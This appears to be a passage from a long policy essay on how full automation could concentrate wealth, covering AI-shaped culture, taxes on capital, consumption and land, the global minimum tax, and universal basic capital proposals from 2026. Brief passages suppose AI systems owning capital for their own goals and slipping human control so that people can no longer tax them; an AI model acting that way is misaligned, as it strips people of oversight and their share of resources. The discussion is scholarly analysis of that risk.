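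Full automation weakens this limit. A movement that persuaded its followers to give up work and study would not become poorer if machines did both. If AI systems also wrote and spread its message, it could outlast the people it harmed. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example of machines helping to preserve culture. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality called Sydney. Users' posts and news stories about it entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

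The old limit was always loose. Smoking, for example, spread across the world although it kills many smokers, mostly after they have worked and raised children. How quickly people learn to resist a harmful product or idea may matter more. If that takes 15 years, an economy growing at 3% a year expands by about 56% in the meantime. At 30% a year it expands 51-fold, so much more could go wrong before people catch up.

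In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that culture has been limited in this way and that losing the limit is dangerous. But he expects people with money to keep controlling what culture gets made, because they will still be its main customers. He also expects that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who flourish. An ideology that openly favours human extinction would also have to overcome a strong instinct to stay alive.

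This reply works well for obvious harms but less well for habits that leave a person comfortable. Today, someone who watches videos for twelve hours a day risks losing her job, and her neighbours notice. If AI managers looked after her capital, her wealth could grow as fast as anyone's while she watched, so people could no longer tell from income who was living badly. They would have to judge by health, friendships and what others said about their own lives, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement.

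### Who decides what people really want

Much of this could describe any society. People have always learned their tastes from parents, neighbours, priests and advertisers. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. If people's preferences were never free of outside influence, it is hard to say that AI has corrupted them.

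Overriding people's choices has dangers of its own. A law that shut the video app at eleven would help the teacher but annoy a nurse just home from a late shift. More seriously, a government that can declare that people don't really want what they buy can also declare that they don't really want what they vote for. People would then lose their power to change the economy's course, on the grounds that this was good for them.

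Edelman and colleagues look for a way to take values seriously without imposing one view of a good life. Some economists already try to correct preferences by excluding choices people make while addicted or misinformed. But somebody has to decide what counts as addiction or full information, and a ranking of options doesn't provide those definitions. Edelman and colleagues therefore propose "thick models of value", which would also represent why a person cares about something and how it fits with her other values.

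Such a model might record that the teacher opens the app to see her sister's videos, that she does so because family matters to her, and that she regrets the rest of the two hours. The app could then show the sister's videos first, and its designers could count ten minutes of use in an evening as a success. The model would also distinguish a change of values that she would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. This partly answers the point about social influence, because other people could still shape her tastes as long as they didn't pressure or manipulate her.

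Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but not what people can say with one. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It also shares the problem they find in corrected preferences. A keen gamer and her parents may disagree about whether her hobby is a value or an addiction, and whoever designs the model has to settle what would count as evidence. The advantage is that people could see and dispute the reasons, whereas a measure such as viewing time contains none.

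A detailed record of why someone cares about her sister would also be useful to a seller who wanted to manipulate her. The app company would still make six times as much from the evening she regrets. It therefore has little reason to use that record for her benefit unless someone pays it for results she values, as some proposed market intermediaries would.

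## Taxing capital in a fast-growing economy

A government whose citizens no longer earn wages has to find something else to tax. Higher rates on the wages that remain would not help for long. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, give a formula for the most that such a tax can raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε (epsilon) measures how strongly people cut their working hours when a tax lowers their take-home pay. Set it at 0.5. If workers receive two-thirds of all income, a wage tax can raise up to 50% of output. If they receive 10%, the limit is 9.5%, and if they receive 1%, it is about 1%. The two economists therefore work out what governments should tax instead. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, as Korinek and Lockwood disclose.)

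### Why the same tax would slow growth

Capital is the obvious replacement, since it would earn nearly all income. In today's economy, a tax on capital income lowers output but does not permanently slow its growth. Suppose a third of output always goes to capital, machines lose 6% of their value a year, and savers keep adding machines until the return after that loss falls to 4%. If the government takes a quarter of this return, savers need 5.3% before tax to keep 4%, so they build fewer machines until the return rises to that level. Output settles about 6% below where it would have been, then grows at its old pace, which depends on new technology.

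Workers lose as well, because they have fewer machines to work with. In this example their wages fall by 4.0 while the tax raises only 3.7, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

Albrecht bases his case against heavy capital taxes on this effect. Savers avoid the tax by consuming instead of saving, and workers end up paying it. The more easily machines replace workers, the more the tax shrinks the capital stock. Even if a worldwide agreement stopped owners from moving capital abroad, they could still build less of it.

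This objection is serious for the decades when most people still live on wages, though it assumes that savers insist on a fixed return and that the economy has had time to adjust. It is much weaker under full automation. In Restrepo's model, extra computing power no longer raises wages, so having less of it would not lower them. And savers who are content with a 4% return will keep investing even if a tax cuts their return from 30% to 22.5%.

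Owners would have less to invest, however, and under full automation that slows growth. In the earlier example, a 30% return with 80% reinvested gave growth of 24% a year. If the government takes 25% of the return and people consume the revenue, owners reinvest 80% of the remaining 22.5%, and growth falls to 18%. After 20 years of continuous compounding, output is 37 times its starting level instead of 122 times. If owners also responded to the tax by reinvesting only 70%, growth would be just under 16%.

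Growth falls in this example because people consume the revenue. If the government invested 80% of it, the economy would still grow by 24%, and the public would own part of the new capital.

### Who is better off in the smaller economy

If net output starts at 100 and most people own no capital, they receive 25 in the first year with the tax and about 915 a year after 20 years. Without the tax, they receive nothing, even though the economy is more than three times as large by then. People as a whole, including the owners, consume 40% of output with the tax and 20% without it. The taxed economy grows more slowly, but most people have higher living standards, and people's share of resources is larger and more widely spread.

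The answer changes if people would have received something anyway. A small but secure share of a faster-growing economy is eventually worth more than a large share of a slower one. After 20 years, people would be better off in the faster economy if they got more than 7.5% of its output. After 40 years, anything above 2.3% would be enough.

A 5% tax would leave growth at 22.8%, but its revenue would take more than 33 years to overtake that of the 25% tax. By then, even the economy with the 25% tax would be over 400 times its original size and might have run short of land or energy. For people alive when full automation arrives, the higher tax is probably better.

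### Taxing what people consume

Many economists would tax consumption instead, because a consumption tax does not reduce the reward for saving. Suppose a sales tax adds 25% to every price. An owner with $125 can buy goods worth $100 before tax today. If she invests the money at 30% for a year, she will have $162.50, which buys goods worth $130 before tax, so waiting still earns her 30%. A 25% tax on her return would cut that to 22.5%.

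Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a government can replace any tax on ordinary returns to capital with a higher consumption tax and leave nobody worse off. The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their relative earning power does not change. A permanent consumption tax works like a one-time tax on the wealth people already have. A 25% consumption tax cuts what that wealth can buy by a fifth, and a 100% tax cuts it by half.

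In the running example, owners consume 20 of the first year's 100. If the revenue from a 100% consumption tax is divided equally among everyone and owners are a tiny minority, half of that consumption, or 10, goes to everyone else. This is less than the 25 they would get from the tax on capital income, but growth stays at 24%, so they are ahead after about 15 years.

No consumption tax could give them more than 20% of output here, because owners reinvest the rest. Very high rates also encourage evasion and home production, such as washing dishes by hand to avoid the tax on a dishwasher. The harm from these distortions grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples the harm. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a US consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all present taxes. They think a much higher tax might need different rates for different goods.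 They also find that once a government can't raise its consumption tax any further, some tax on capital income is worth having, because a small one barely discourages saving.

The same reasoning applies to taxes designed for AI. A charge on a household's chatbot subscription or robot cleaner is a consumption tax. A yearly charge on every factory robot, or on a company's computing hardware, is a tax on capital, so it slows investment.

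A flat consumption tax redistributes consumption but not ownership of capital. In the earlier saving example, the patient group would still own half of all capital after 38 years. Its members could also put off consuming until a friendlier government lowered the rate. *Capital in the 22nd Century* accepts that the tax is efficient but recommends taxing capital progressively, so that a few people do not end up with the means of production and the power that comes with them.

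### Taxing large fortunes

To stop the patient group from pulling ahead, a tax would have to cut its growth from 27% a year to everyone else's 15%. A 44% tax on the group's return would do this, as would a yearly wealth tax of about 13%, a rate that would soon wipe out most fortunes today. With a flat 25% tax on everyone's return, the patient group would still come to own half, but in 51 years instead of 38.

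The savers who concentrate wealth also produce the fastest growth. Without the 44% tax, the economy's growth rate would climb towards 27% as their share of wealth rose. With the tax, it would stay at 15% if people consumed the revenue.

In his *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, argues that the cost of taxing capital matters less when everyone is rich. He also notes that most countries already tax dividends, interest and profits, even though standard theory implies they shouldn't. He thinks this is partly because people accept an economic system more readily when its biggest winners pay. That benefit is hard to measure, but it is directly relevant to whether citizens would tolerate the concentration of wealth that full automation might bring.

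Inheritance taxes may do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital. People seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will consume. Trammell and Patel also cite evidence that around half of inherited wealth is left over because someone died earlier than planned. They suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn.

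In a fast-growing economy, an inheritance tax would have to be very high to stop the patient group from pulling ahead, because it is collected only once a generation. Over 30 years, the group's wealth would grow about 37 times as much as other people's, and only a 97% tax would cancel that lead. At a 3% return, a 30% tax would be enough. The tax would be collected even less often if people lived much longer, and a foundation would never owe it because foundations don't die.

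Trammell and Patel also consider extending to individuals the minimum spending rule that already applies to US foundations. At the 15% a year needed to hold back a foundation, the rule would also stop the patient group from pulling ahead. The government would confiscate any part of the required amount that people didn't spend, so the rule amounts to a 100% tax on saving above a limit. It is simple, and politicians need not call it a tax. But by itself it gives poorer people nothing, since the rich can spend the money on themselves. Some would also claim that investments, such as research, were spending. The rule would work better alongside a consumption tax, which at a rate of 100% would give the government half of everything the rich were required to spend.

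Trammell and Patel suggest that people with little capital might need the opposite rule, a government limit on how fast they can spend it, because without wages they could hardly earn it back.

### Taxing land

A land tax avoids both main problems with taxing capital, because it doesn't reduce the supply of land and owners can't move land abroad. Albrecht cites the economist Basil Halperin, who noted that governments could still tax land or consumption even if labour earned nothing.

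A tax on land and other natural resources cannot raise more than the income they earn, however. If an acre earns $100 a year in rent and the tax is $101, nobody will want to own it. In Trammell and Patel's account, land and natural resources together earn about 5% of income. City land would add to the total, but much of its value comes from being near other people and businesses, which may matter less once capital can work anywhere. Assessors would also have to separate a field's value from that of its irrigation system.

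Korinek and Lockwood would extend the principle to monopoly profits and to other things in fixed supply, including radio frequencies, satellite orbits and some unique datasets. If a few AI companies earned far more than they needed to justify their investment, a government could take most of the excess without slowing them down, but it would have to distinguish that excess from a fair reward for risk. Land would become a much larger source of revenue if growth made it scarce, and tenants would most need the money then.

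| Policy | Revenue | Effect on growth | Effect on who owns capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat consumption tax, paid back equally | Limited by how much people consume | Small | Very little |
| Flat 25% tax on capital income | 25% of output | Falls from 24% to 18% | Delays concentration |
| Progressive tax on wealth or capital income | Rises as the top group gets richer | Slows the fastest savers most | Can stop concentration |
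| Inheritance tax | Large, but once a generation | Probably smaller for the same revenue | Needs rates near 100% when returns are high |
| Minimum spending rule | None directly | Slower, because the rich consume more | Can stop concentration |
| Land tax | About 5% of output at present | Small | Little |

### When owners consume almost nothing

Consumption taxes raise little if capital belongs to AI systems, or to people who already have everything they want and reinvest nearly all their income. For this case, Korinek and Lockwood treat capital like a growing forest and ask how much people should harvest each year. In their model, an AI entity owns all capital, spends some of it on its own goals and reinvests the rest, while people live entirely on the tax. The tax applies to both the capital and the year's return.

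In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year, however fast the capital grows. But the result depends on how people value extra consumption as they get richer. If they are less willing to give up consumption now for the sake of a much richer future, the best tax rate is about 11% when capital earns 20% and 14% when it earns 30%.

At a 30% return, a 4% harvest allows growth of about 25% a year and a 14% harvest allows about 12%. After 20 years, capital is 84 times its original size at the lower rate and 9 times at the higher one, although the higher rate gives people three and a half times as much in the first year. Growth figures alone cannot settle which rate is better, because the choice depends on how much people want to leave for later.

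Weinzierl raises a more basic doubt by asking why AI systems that are no longer under human control would let people tax them. The harvest model therefore describes how people should use a power to tax, but they would first have to secure it.

### How quickly capital could leave

A robot factory is hard to ship abroad, but its owner can build the next one in another country. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she reinvests all her returns in the other. If nothing wears out, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after a little over eight years at a 5% return, or about a year and a half at a 30% return. Equipment that becomes obsolete quickly would shorten both periods, because she would also put its replacements in the low-tax country.

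Factories today also need workers with the right skills nearby, which limits where owners can put their capital. Full automation would remove this limit. Trammell and Patel add that owners might eventually put machines in international waters or in space, where no country has jurisdiction.

Today, other countries can pressure a tax haven because its population limits the size of its economy. A 2010 US law threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the US if they hid American clients, and Switzerland gave up its bank secrecy. Such threats might not work if robots let a haven's economy grow without more people. If a country with a tenth of the world's capital attracted all new investment, and world capital grew by 24% a year, that country would have more capital than all others combined after about two and a half years. It could then threaten the countries that tried to punish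 it.

To prevent this, governments would have to agree on a minimum rate and on what counts as income. They would need to inspect one another's rules, limit subsidies that refund the tax, and collect the tax themselves when another country did not. They would have to include every country big enough to gain by staying out, and do this before investment moved. Trammell and Patel hope that AI could help by detecting cheating and making promises easier to enforce, but it could equally help owners find gaps in the rules.

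### The global minimum tax as a test

Governments have already tried a modest version of this. Over 135 countries joined a tax deal in 2021 that included a minimum rate of 15% on the profits of multinationals with revenue above €750 million, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. If a subsidiary earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, up to $10 million more is due. According to GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026), the country where the subsidiary operates can collect this first, then the parent company's country, and finally other countries where the group does business, so if a tax haven doesn't collect the money, another country can.

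This design has worked better than one might have expected. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, notes that more than 60 countries, including most former tax havens, had introduced the tax by August 2026. Saudi Arabia will follow in January 2027 (Ata, 2026, *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*).

The United States rejected the deal in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied it to American firms. A year later, 147 countries and territories agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the two rules that let other countries collect the tax that a low-tax country doesn't. These groups still pay any minimum tax a country charges on profits earned within its borders (EY, 2026). The US has its own minimum tax, but according to Bruegel, its rate is 14% and its base is much narrower than the deal's. When the agreement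 was announced, only the US qualified for the exemption (RSM, 2026).

Opinions differ on how much damage this did. Bruegel (2026) judges that the tax survived but gave the US a competitive advantage. *EU Panel Seeks Fixes For 'Imbalances' From Pillar 2 Carveout* (Olivo, 2026) reports that a European Parliament committee also complained that European companies were at a disadvantage. *OECD collapse will lock in countries’ tax losses to US firms*, from the campaigners at the Tax Justice Network, accuses other governments of giving up their right to tax businesses within their own borders. That overstates the loss, since those governments can still charge the domestic minimum tax.

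Countries have also begun to compete through subsidies. Israeli legislators feared that the minimum tax would drive large companies away, so the finance ministry proposed new incentives for technology firms, according to Globes' *האוצר מנסה לקדם מס חברות מינימלי. מה זה אומר?*. Bruegel worries that the 2026 agreement's generous treatment of such incentives could push the rates companies actually pay below 15%. According to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026), governments published a method for checking one another's laws in September 2026. Until then, each country had assessed those laws for itself.

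The experience supports a low minimum rate more than the heavy, progressive taxes that Trammell and Patel have in mind. Even at 15%, the United States, which has the largest economy and many of the leading AI companies, obtained special treatment. The rules also exempt some of the income linked to payroll and physical assets, because they mainly target profits that companies shift on paper. In an automated economy, robots and data centres would be physical assets, so a company that really moved its production to a low-tax country could keep part of the tax benefit. More than four years passed between the original deal and the American exemption, and an economy growing by 24% a year would have grown to more than two and a half times its original size in that time.

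## Giving everyone a share of the capital

Trammell points out in Patel's interview that how a government raises money from capital and what it then gives people are separate choices. A government could tax broadly and send everyone a cheque, or it could spend the same revenue on company shares and hand those out. He prefers buying shares to seizing a single well-known company.

Universal basic capital gives every person an owned stake in productive capital, either instead of a cash payment or alongside one. Imas would rather make people ordinary shareholders because he worries about their depending on a government payment. Today most people can earn a living whoever is in office, because they own their labour. If machines did all the work and people lived on a monthly payment, the next government could stop it and leave them with nothing to fall back on.

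### Cash, funds, stakes and computing

Whether a cash payment preserves people's share of resources depends on how the law sets the amount. Suppose the payment costs 10% of output in the first year. If it rises only with prices, it will still buy as much after 20 years of 24% annual growth, but it will cost only about 0.14% of output. If the law fixes it at 10% of output, people's share holds. A legislature can cancel either version, and it can also cancel a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings and shrinks as people earn more. But Imas says a negative income tax would protect people from the day it became law, while shares handed out today would yield little within six months. He expects governments to combine several policies.

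A public fund holds shares on everyone's behalf and pays out part of what they earn. It can cover newborns automatically, but a legislature can spend the money on something else, and whoever appoints the managers gains influence over the companies. Under universal basic capital, each person holds shares in their own name. To take the shares back, a government would have to confiscate or tax them, which would alarm other shareholders too. However, people may sell the shares they are given.

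Some people in the technology industry would give everyone computing power instead. Black Enterprise's *Here's How Tech Leaders Envision The World After AI Wipes Out Millions* (2026) describes "basic compute" as guaranteed access for everyone to AI tools and the machines that run them, much like a public utility. People would have a right to use machines that someone else owns, so the provider could cut them off or change the terms.

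A fixed amount of computing could soon be worth very little. Moore's law describes the steady fall in the cost of computing, and Trammell's pessimistic reading is that the value of computation halves every 18 months. At that rate an allowance would lose 99.9% of its value in 15 years, although AI chip rents have risen recently, which shows that this isn't inevitable. A fixed fraction of all computing would hold its value better. If people could rent it out, it would work much like owning part of a data centre. The best argument for guaranteed access is that even someone with no money would have a capable AI adviser, but she would still need food and a home.

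| What people get | Who holds the asset | Who can take it away | People's share of resources as the economy grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payment | Nobody; taxes pay for it | The legislature, in any budget | Falls unless the law ties the payment to output |
| Public fund | The state | The legislature, or managers who invest badly | Holds if the fund reinvests enough |
| Individual stake | Each person | A government that confiscates or taxes it, or the owner by selling | Holds for people who keep it and reinvest |
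| Access to computing | Whoever runs the data centres | The provider | Falls if the amount is fixed |

### How much a fund can pay out

A fund grows by its return minus what it pays out. To keep its share of all capital, it has to grow at least as fast as everyone else's capital, so

highest payout rate = net return − growth rate of the economy

With a 30% return and 24% growth, the limit is 6% of the fund's value a year. A fund worth $100 billion could pay out $6 billion in the first year and would have to reinvest the other $24 billion it earned. The $6 billion is a fifth of its return, the same fraction that private owners consume in this example. A public fund therefore keeps its share only if it reinvests at least as large a fraction of its return as private owners do on average. If private owners began to reinvest 90% of their returns, growth would rise towards 27% and the limit would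 fall towards 3%.

The next table follows a fund that starts with $100 and is too small to affect the economy's growth.

| Payout rate | Share of all capital after 20 years, compared with the start | Payment in the first year | Yearly payment after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.8 times | $3 | $664 |
| 6% | the same | $6 | $729 |
| 10% | 45% | $10 | $546 |
| 15% | 17% | $15 | $301 |
| 30% | 0.8% | $30 | $30 |

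A government that raised the payout from 6% to 10% would give people more money for almost 13 years and less every year after that. Few politicians plan 13 years ahead, and older voters might not live to see the loss, so a fund is under constant pressure to pay out too much.

Even a fund that follows the rule gives people only a modest share of output. If it owns a quarter of all capital, it earns a quarter of net output and pays out a fifth of that, or 5% of the total. A 25% tax on capital income would give people five times as much in the first year but would slow growth. The rule matters less as the fund gets bigger. A fund that owned all capital would keep its whole share whatever it paid out, and the payout would determine how fast the economy grew.

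### What Norway and Alaska have done

Since 2017 the Norwegian government's guideline has been to spend about 3% of its oil fund's value in an average year, which is what it estimates the fund will earn after inflation over the long run. The money goes into the national budget rather than to individuals. Spending only the expected return protects what the fund can buy but not its share of the world's capital. If a fund earns 3% after inflation, spends all of it and receives no new oil money, it stays the same size while the world economy grows. Its share halves in about 23 years if the economy grows 3% a year, and in about three years if it grows 24% a year.

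Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Since 1982, nearly every resident, including children, has received an equal yearly dividend, which was $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a combination of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people in work, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. People may have wanted to work slightly less, but their extra spending also created jobs in local shops. The result is reassuring about small payments, but it is weak evidence about the effects of an income that replaces wages.

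Alaska's legislature can't spend the fund's principal unless voters amend the constitution, but it can decide what to do with the earnings. In 2016, after the oil price fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, leaving a dividend of $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court upheld his veto the following year. Alaska had paid the dividend for 34 years and almost every voter received it, but the governor could still halve it to cover a budget shortfall. If Alaskans had owned the shares themselves, he would have needed a new tax to take that money.

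### When people can sell their stakes

With individual stakes, each owner decides how much to reinvest, rather than a fund's managers deciding for everybody. Suppose everyone receives $10,000 of capital in an economy with the same 30% return and 24% growth. Someone who spends 6% of their stake each year has about $1.2 million after 20 years, from which they can spend $73,000 a year. Someone who spends 35% a year, which is more than the stake earns, has about $3,700 left. Someone who sells immediately to pay for an operation has no capital left and, without wages, no way to buy back in.

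If 5% of the remaining holders sold all their shares each year, only 36% of the original holders would still own any after 20 years. The buyers would mostly be people with capital to spare, so ownership would become concentrated again, this time through voluntary sales.

A ban on selling would prevent this. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel compare a limit on how fast people may spend their capital to Social Security, the US state pension, which people can't draw while they are young. But a ban would also stop the friend from paying for his operation, and a bank is unlikely to lend against an asset it could never sell. An owner who couldn't sell shares in a failing company would lose everything. A government could also easily tax or seize locked accounts, because it would know where they all were and the owners couldn't move them abroad. A milder rule would let people switch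 investments freely and spend up to 6% a year, with exceptions for emergencies.

Alaska has also tested a ban on selling shares. In 1971 the US Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by giving land and money to new corporations and giving shares in them to each Native person then alive. The ban was set to last 20 years, but before it ran out, Congress extended it at every corporation whose shareholders did not vote to end it. The corporations remained Native-owned, but children born after 1971 received no shares unless they inherited some or the existing shareholders voted to issue more.

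Giving later children an equal stake would be expensive. A child born after 20 years of 24% growth would need 122 times as much capital as one born at the start to own the same share of the economy. If the government paid for this, large families would gain wealth relative to small ones, since each child would receive a full stake. Trammell and Patel similarly argue that any lasting cap on inequality could leave the future to the groups with the highest birth rates.

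### Owning a piece of everything

Somebody also has to choose which shares people get, which Imas calls the main problem with universal basic capital. In Patel's example, people hold Anthropic shares that become worthless while some unknown robotics company takes over the market. Indexing avoids having to guess which firms will succeed, because people hold a piece of every firm.

However, an ordinary index fund holds only publicly traded firms. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently. The usual explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't judge, and publishing the details would help its rivals. Small investors therefore offer less for the shares than large ones who can investigate. If the rich came to own almost everything, firms would have even less reason to list their shares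 publicly, because the public would have little money to invest.

When private firms earn more than listed ones, a public fund that holds only listed shares can pay out less. Suppose all capital earns 30% a year on average, but private firms hold 19% of it and earn 40%. Listed firms then earn about 27.7%, so the fund can pay out 3.7% a year instead of 6% before its share of all capital starts to fall. If private firms held only 8% of capital, the fund could pay out 5.1%.

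Trammell is not very worried about this. Listed companies still make up well over 80% of the market value of all but the smallest US firms, and they own stakes in private ones. He expects AI to make the paperwork for listing easier, and he guessed in the interview that OpenAI and Anthropic would go public before long.

He has been right about Anthropic, whose shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. SpaceX, which had taken over the AI developer xAI, listed in June. OpenAI still appears to be privately held. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, not counting shares it may still have to issue. The offering was roughly 7% of the company. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq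 in record-breaking IPO*, reports that up to a fifth of it was for small investors, so they could buy up to about 1.5% of Anthropic at that price. Everyone else had to wait until trading opened, when the price was a third higher.

The founders, staff and private investors had by then received all the growth from nothing to $1.1 trillion. Savers with broad index funds had a small part of it indirectly, through Amazon and Google, which each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic. Listing lets the public benefit from Anthropic's profits but gives it very little control. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so ordinary shareholders could not change the company's course even if they all agreed.

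Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest savers' deposits more freely, so that small savings, once pooled, would earn the same returns as large ones. Governments could also tax private firms more heavily than publicly traded ones. The most extreme proposal they mention comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests merging the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, or even one, which the state would regulate like a water company.

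How much any of this matters depends on who profits from AI. Imas compares electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the businesses and households that used it, with social media, whose profits went mostly to the platforms. If AI turns out like electricity, a broad stock index will capture the gains because every surviving company will use AI. Freely available models that stay only a few months behind the best would make that outcome more likely. Even then, an index can't recover what AI managers keep inside firms.

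Most families would start with very little to index, because their main asset is a house. High returns make even small savings valuable, but a family with no shares would still have only its house. If a family has $200,000 in a house that keeps its value and $2,000 in shares that grow by 24% a year, the shares are worth more than the house after about 19 years.

Poor countries are in the same position on a larger scale. Patel guesses that Nigeria owns little of Anthropic or of SK Hynix, a Korean maker of memory chips. Trammell would prioritize buying such assets over retraining workers, though he would do both. He has no strong view on whether the state or its citizens should own them.

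Waiting would be costly. A country that produces 0.2% of world output and invests 5% of its income abroad for ten years would end up with foreign assets worth half a year's income, ignoring returns. If the world's capital is worth five years of world output, those assets are 0.02% of all capital, a tenth of the country's former share of output. That share would replace the country's old income only once the world economy had grown tenfold, and its people would need other income until then.

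### Land and income reserved for people

People whose stake grows as fast as the economy can also keep up with other bidders for land, as long as land takes a steady part of everyone's spending. Many people would not have such a stake, and Korinek lists two ways to protect them directly. One is a subsistence income, a regular payment large enough to live on. The other is "human reservation", which gives people restricted property rights over some resources.

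A subsistence income has to follow the prices of the things people need to survive. Suppose the land and energy used to provide a person's food and housing cost $10,000 a year, and their prices rise 1,000-fold. She then needs $10 million a year. Korinek adds that technology may reduce the payment. If it cuts the land and energy she needs by 90%, $1 million is enough. Tying the payment to an ordinary price index would be dangerous, because cheap robots and gadgets could hold the index down while rents rose to more than she could afford.

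Reserving land avoids the problem of setting the payment, because people hold the land itself. If they hold 40% of all land and land earns 5% of all income, they receive 2% of all income from the reserve, even if they own nothing else. The restriction on selling is essential because a family offered 1,000 times the old price for its farm might well accept, and its grandchildren would then have to rent at the new price.

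Restricted rights protect people only as long as the government upholds them. In 1887 the United States began dividing Native American tribes' land into individual plots. Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. The government sold some of the land as surplus, and many of the new owners sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Settlers wanted the land, and Congress changed the rules in their favour. Firms looking for sites for solar panels could put the same pressure on a government to open up a human reserve.

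### What politicians and companies proposed in 2026

Universal basic capital entered American politics in May 2026, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told a conference that people need ownership instead of charity, according to NCEO's *California Governor's Executive Order on AI Supports EO*. Two days later he signed an executive order on AI and jobs. The press release from the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), lists "universal basic capital concepts" among the policies the state will explore.

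California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026) directs officials to review severance pay in the form of shares and to support worker-owned companies. It also calls for advice on directing part of AI companies' revenue to projects that serve the public and on securing computing power for research. Worker ownership would help during the transition, but a fully automated firm has no workers to own it. The closest thing in the order to a stake for everyone is CalKIDS, an existing program that invests up to $1,500 for each child's education and career. Over 18 years, $1,500 grows to about $3,700 at a 5% annual return and to about $330,000 at 30%.

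The order does not have the force of law, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026), and its main products are reports due between August and November. Xavier Becerra, who won the election to succeed Newsom, will be responsible for acting on them. He made no commitments on tax at his first news conference after the election, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California's contemplative governor-elect still mulling over how to lower prices, provide healthcare* (2026).

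Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in a bill he introduced on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and put the shares in a public fund. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and proposes initially paying out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is just over $1,000 for each American. Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI work so that the public would own half of the AI business itself.

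In the 30% return example, a 5% payout is just within the limit. But fast-growing companies often pay no dividends. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 and has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal. The fund would probably have to sell shares to pay people. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, its stake in the companies would fall from 50% to 18% in 20 years. The remaining shares might still grow in value as fast as the economy, but the public would lose most of its votes.

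Those votes are central to the plan. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use them to block decisions that hurt the public. This would do more than the other proposals to help people change the economy's course, but it would also give a president and a Senate majority a great deal of power over AI. The fund would hold shares only in AI companies, so it would not be an index fund. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. But if share prices halved, the dividend would halve too.

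Critics told The Center Square that the tax would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad. A one-time tax does little to discourage new investment if investors believe it won't be repeated, but they may doubt that, because a government that has taken half of a company once could do it again.

The bill has not become law. The general idea has some support in the Trump administration. Vice President JD Vance has said that President Trump favours giving Americans a stake in AI companies and prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders' AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) describes the bill as going far beyond anything the White House or the AI companies have suggested.

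Sam Altman of OpenAI has promoted an AI dividend, though Black Enterprise notes that it is unclear where the money would come from. He proposed one way to fund it in a 2021 essay. Large companies would hand over 2.5% of their value each year in shares, private landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash, and a national fund would divide both among all adults. If nobody sold any shares, the public would own half of those companies after about 27 years. Altman also wanted to stop people from selling or borrowing against their future payments. These proposals do not bind OpenAI, which has already revised one promise to share its profits.

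All these American schemes leave out most of the world's people. In a November column for Mint, Kaushik Basu, a Cornell economist who once advised India's government, proposes a "universal basic share" that would entitle everyone to part of global profits. If the world's owners of capital earned $40 trillion a year, a tenth of that would give each of 8.3 billion people about $480, which would matter much more to someone in rural Nigeria than to someone in California.

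A permanent right to a tenth of all profits works much like a 10% tax on capital income, so it has the same weakness. Basu expects that a country adopting it alone could lose enough capital to devastate its economy. He therefore wants an international agreement, and cites the World Trade Organization as proof that countries can make agreements that once looked impossible. The recent history of the global minimum tax suggests that reaching such an agreement would be the hardest part. Basu has so far presented the idea at two conferences, and he says that many details remain open.

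## Rules for AI agents, firms and the pace of growth

Taxes and share ownership determine who gets the income from an automated economy, but whoever runs the machines still decides what they do. A family could receive a large dividend from firms whose AI agents mislead it and whose data centres keep it awake at night. Some proposals would therefore regulate these decisions directly.

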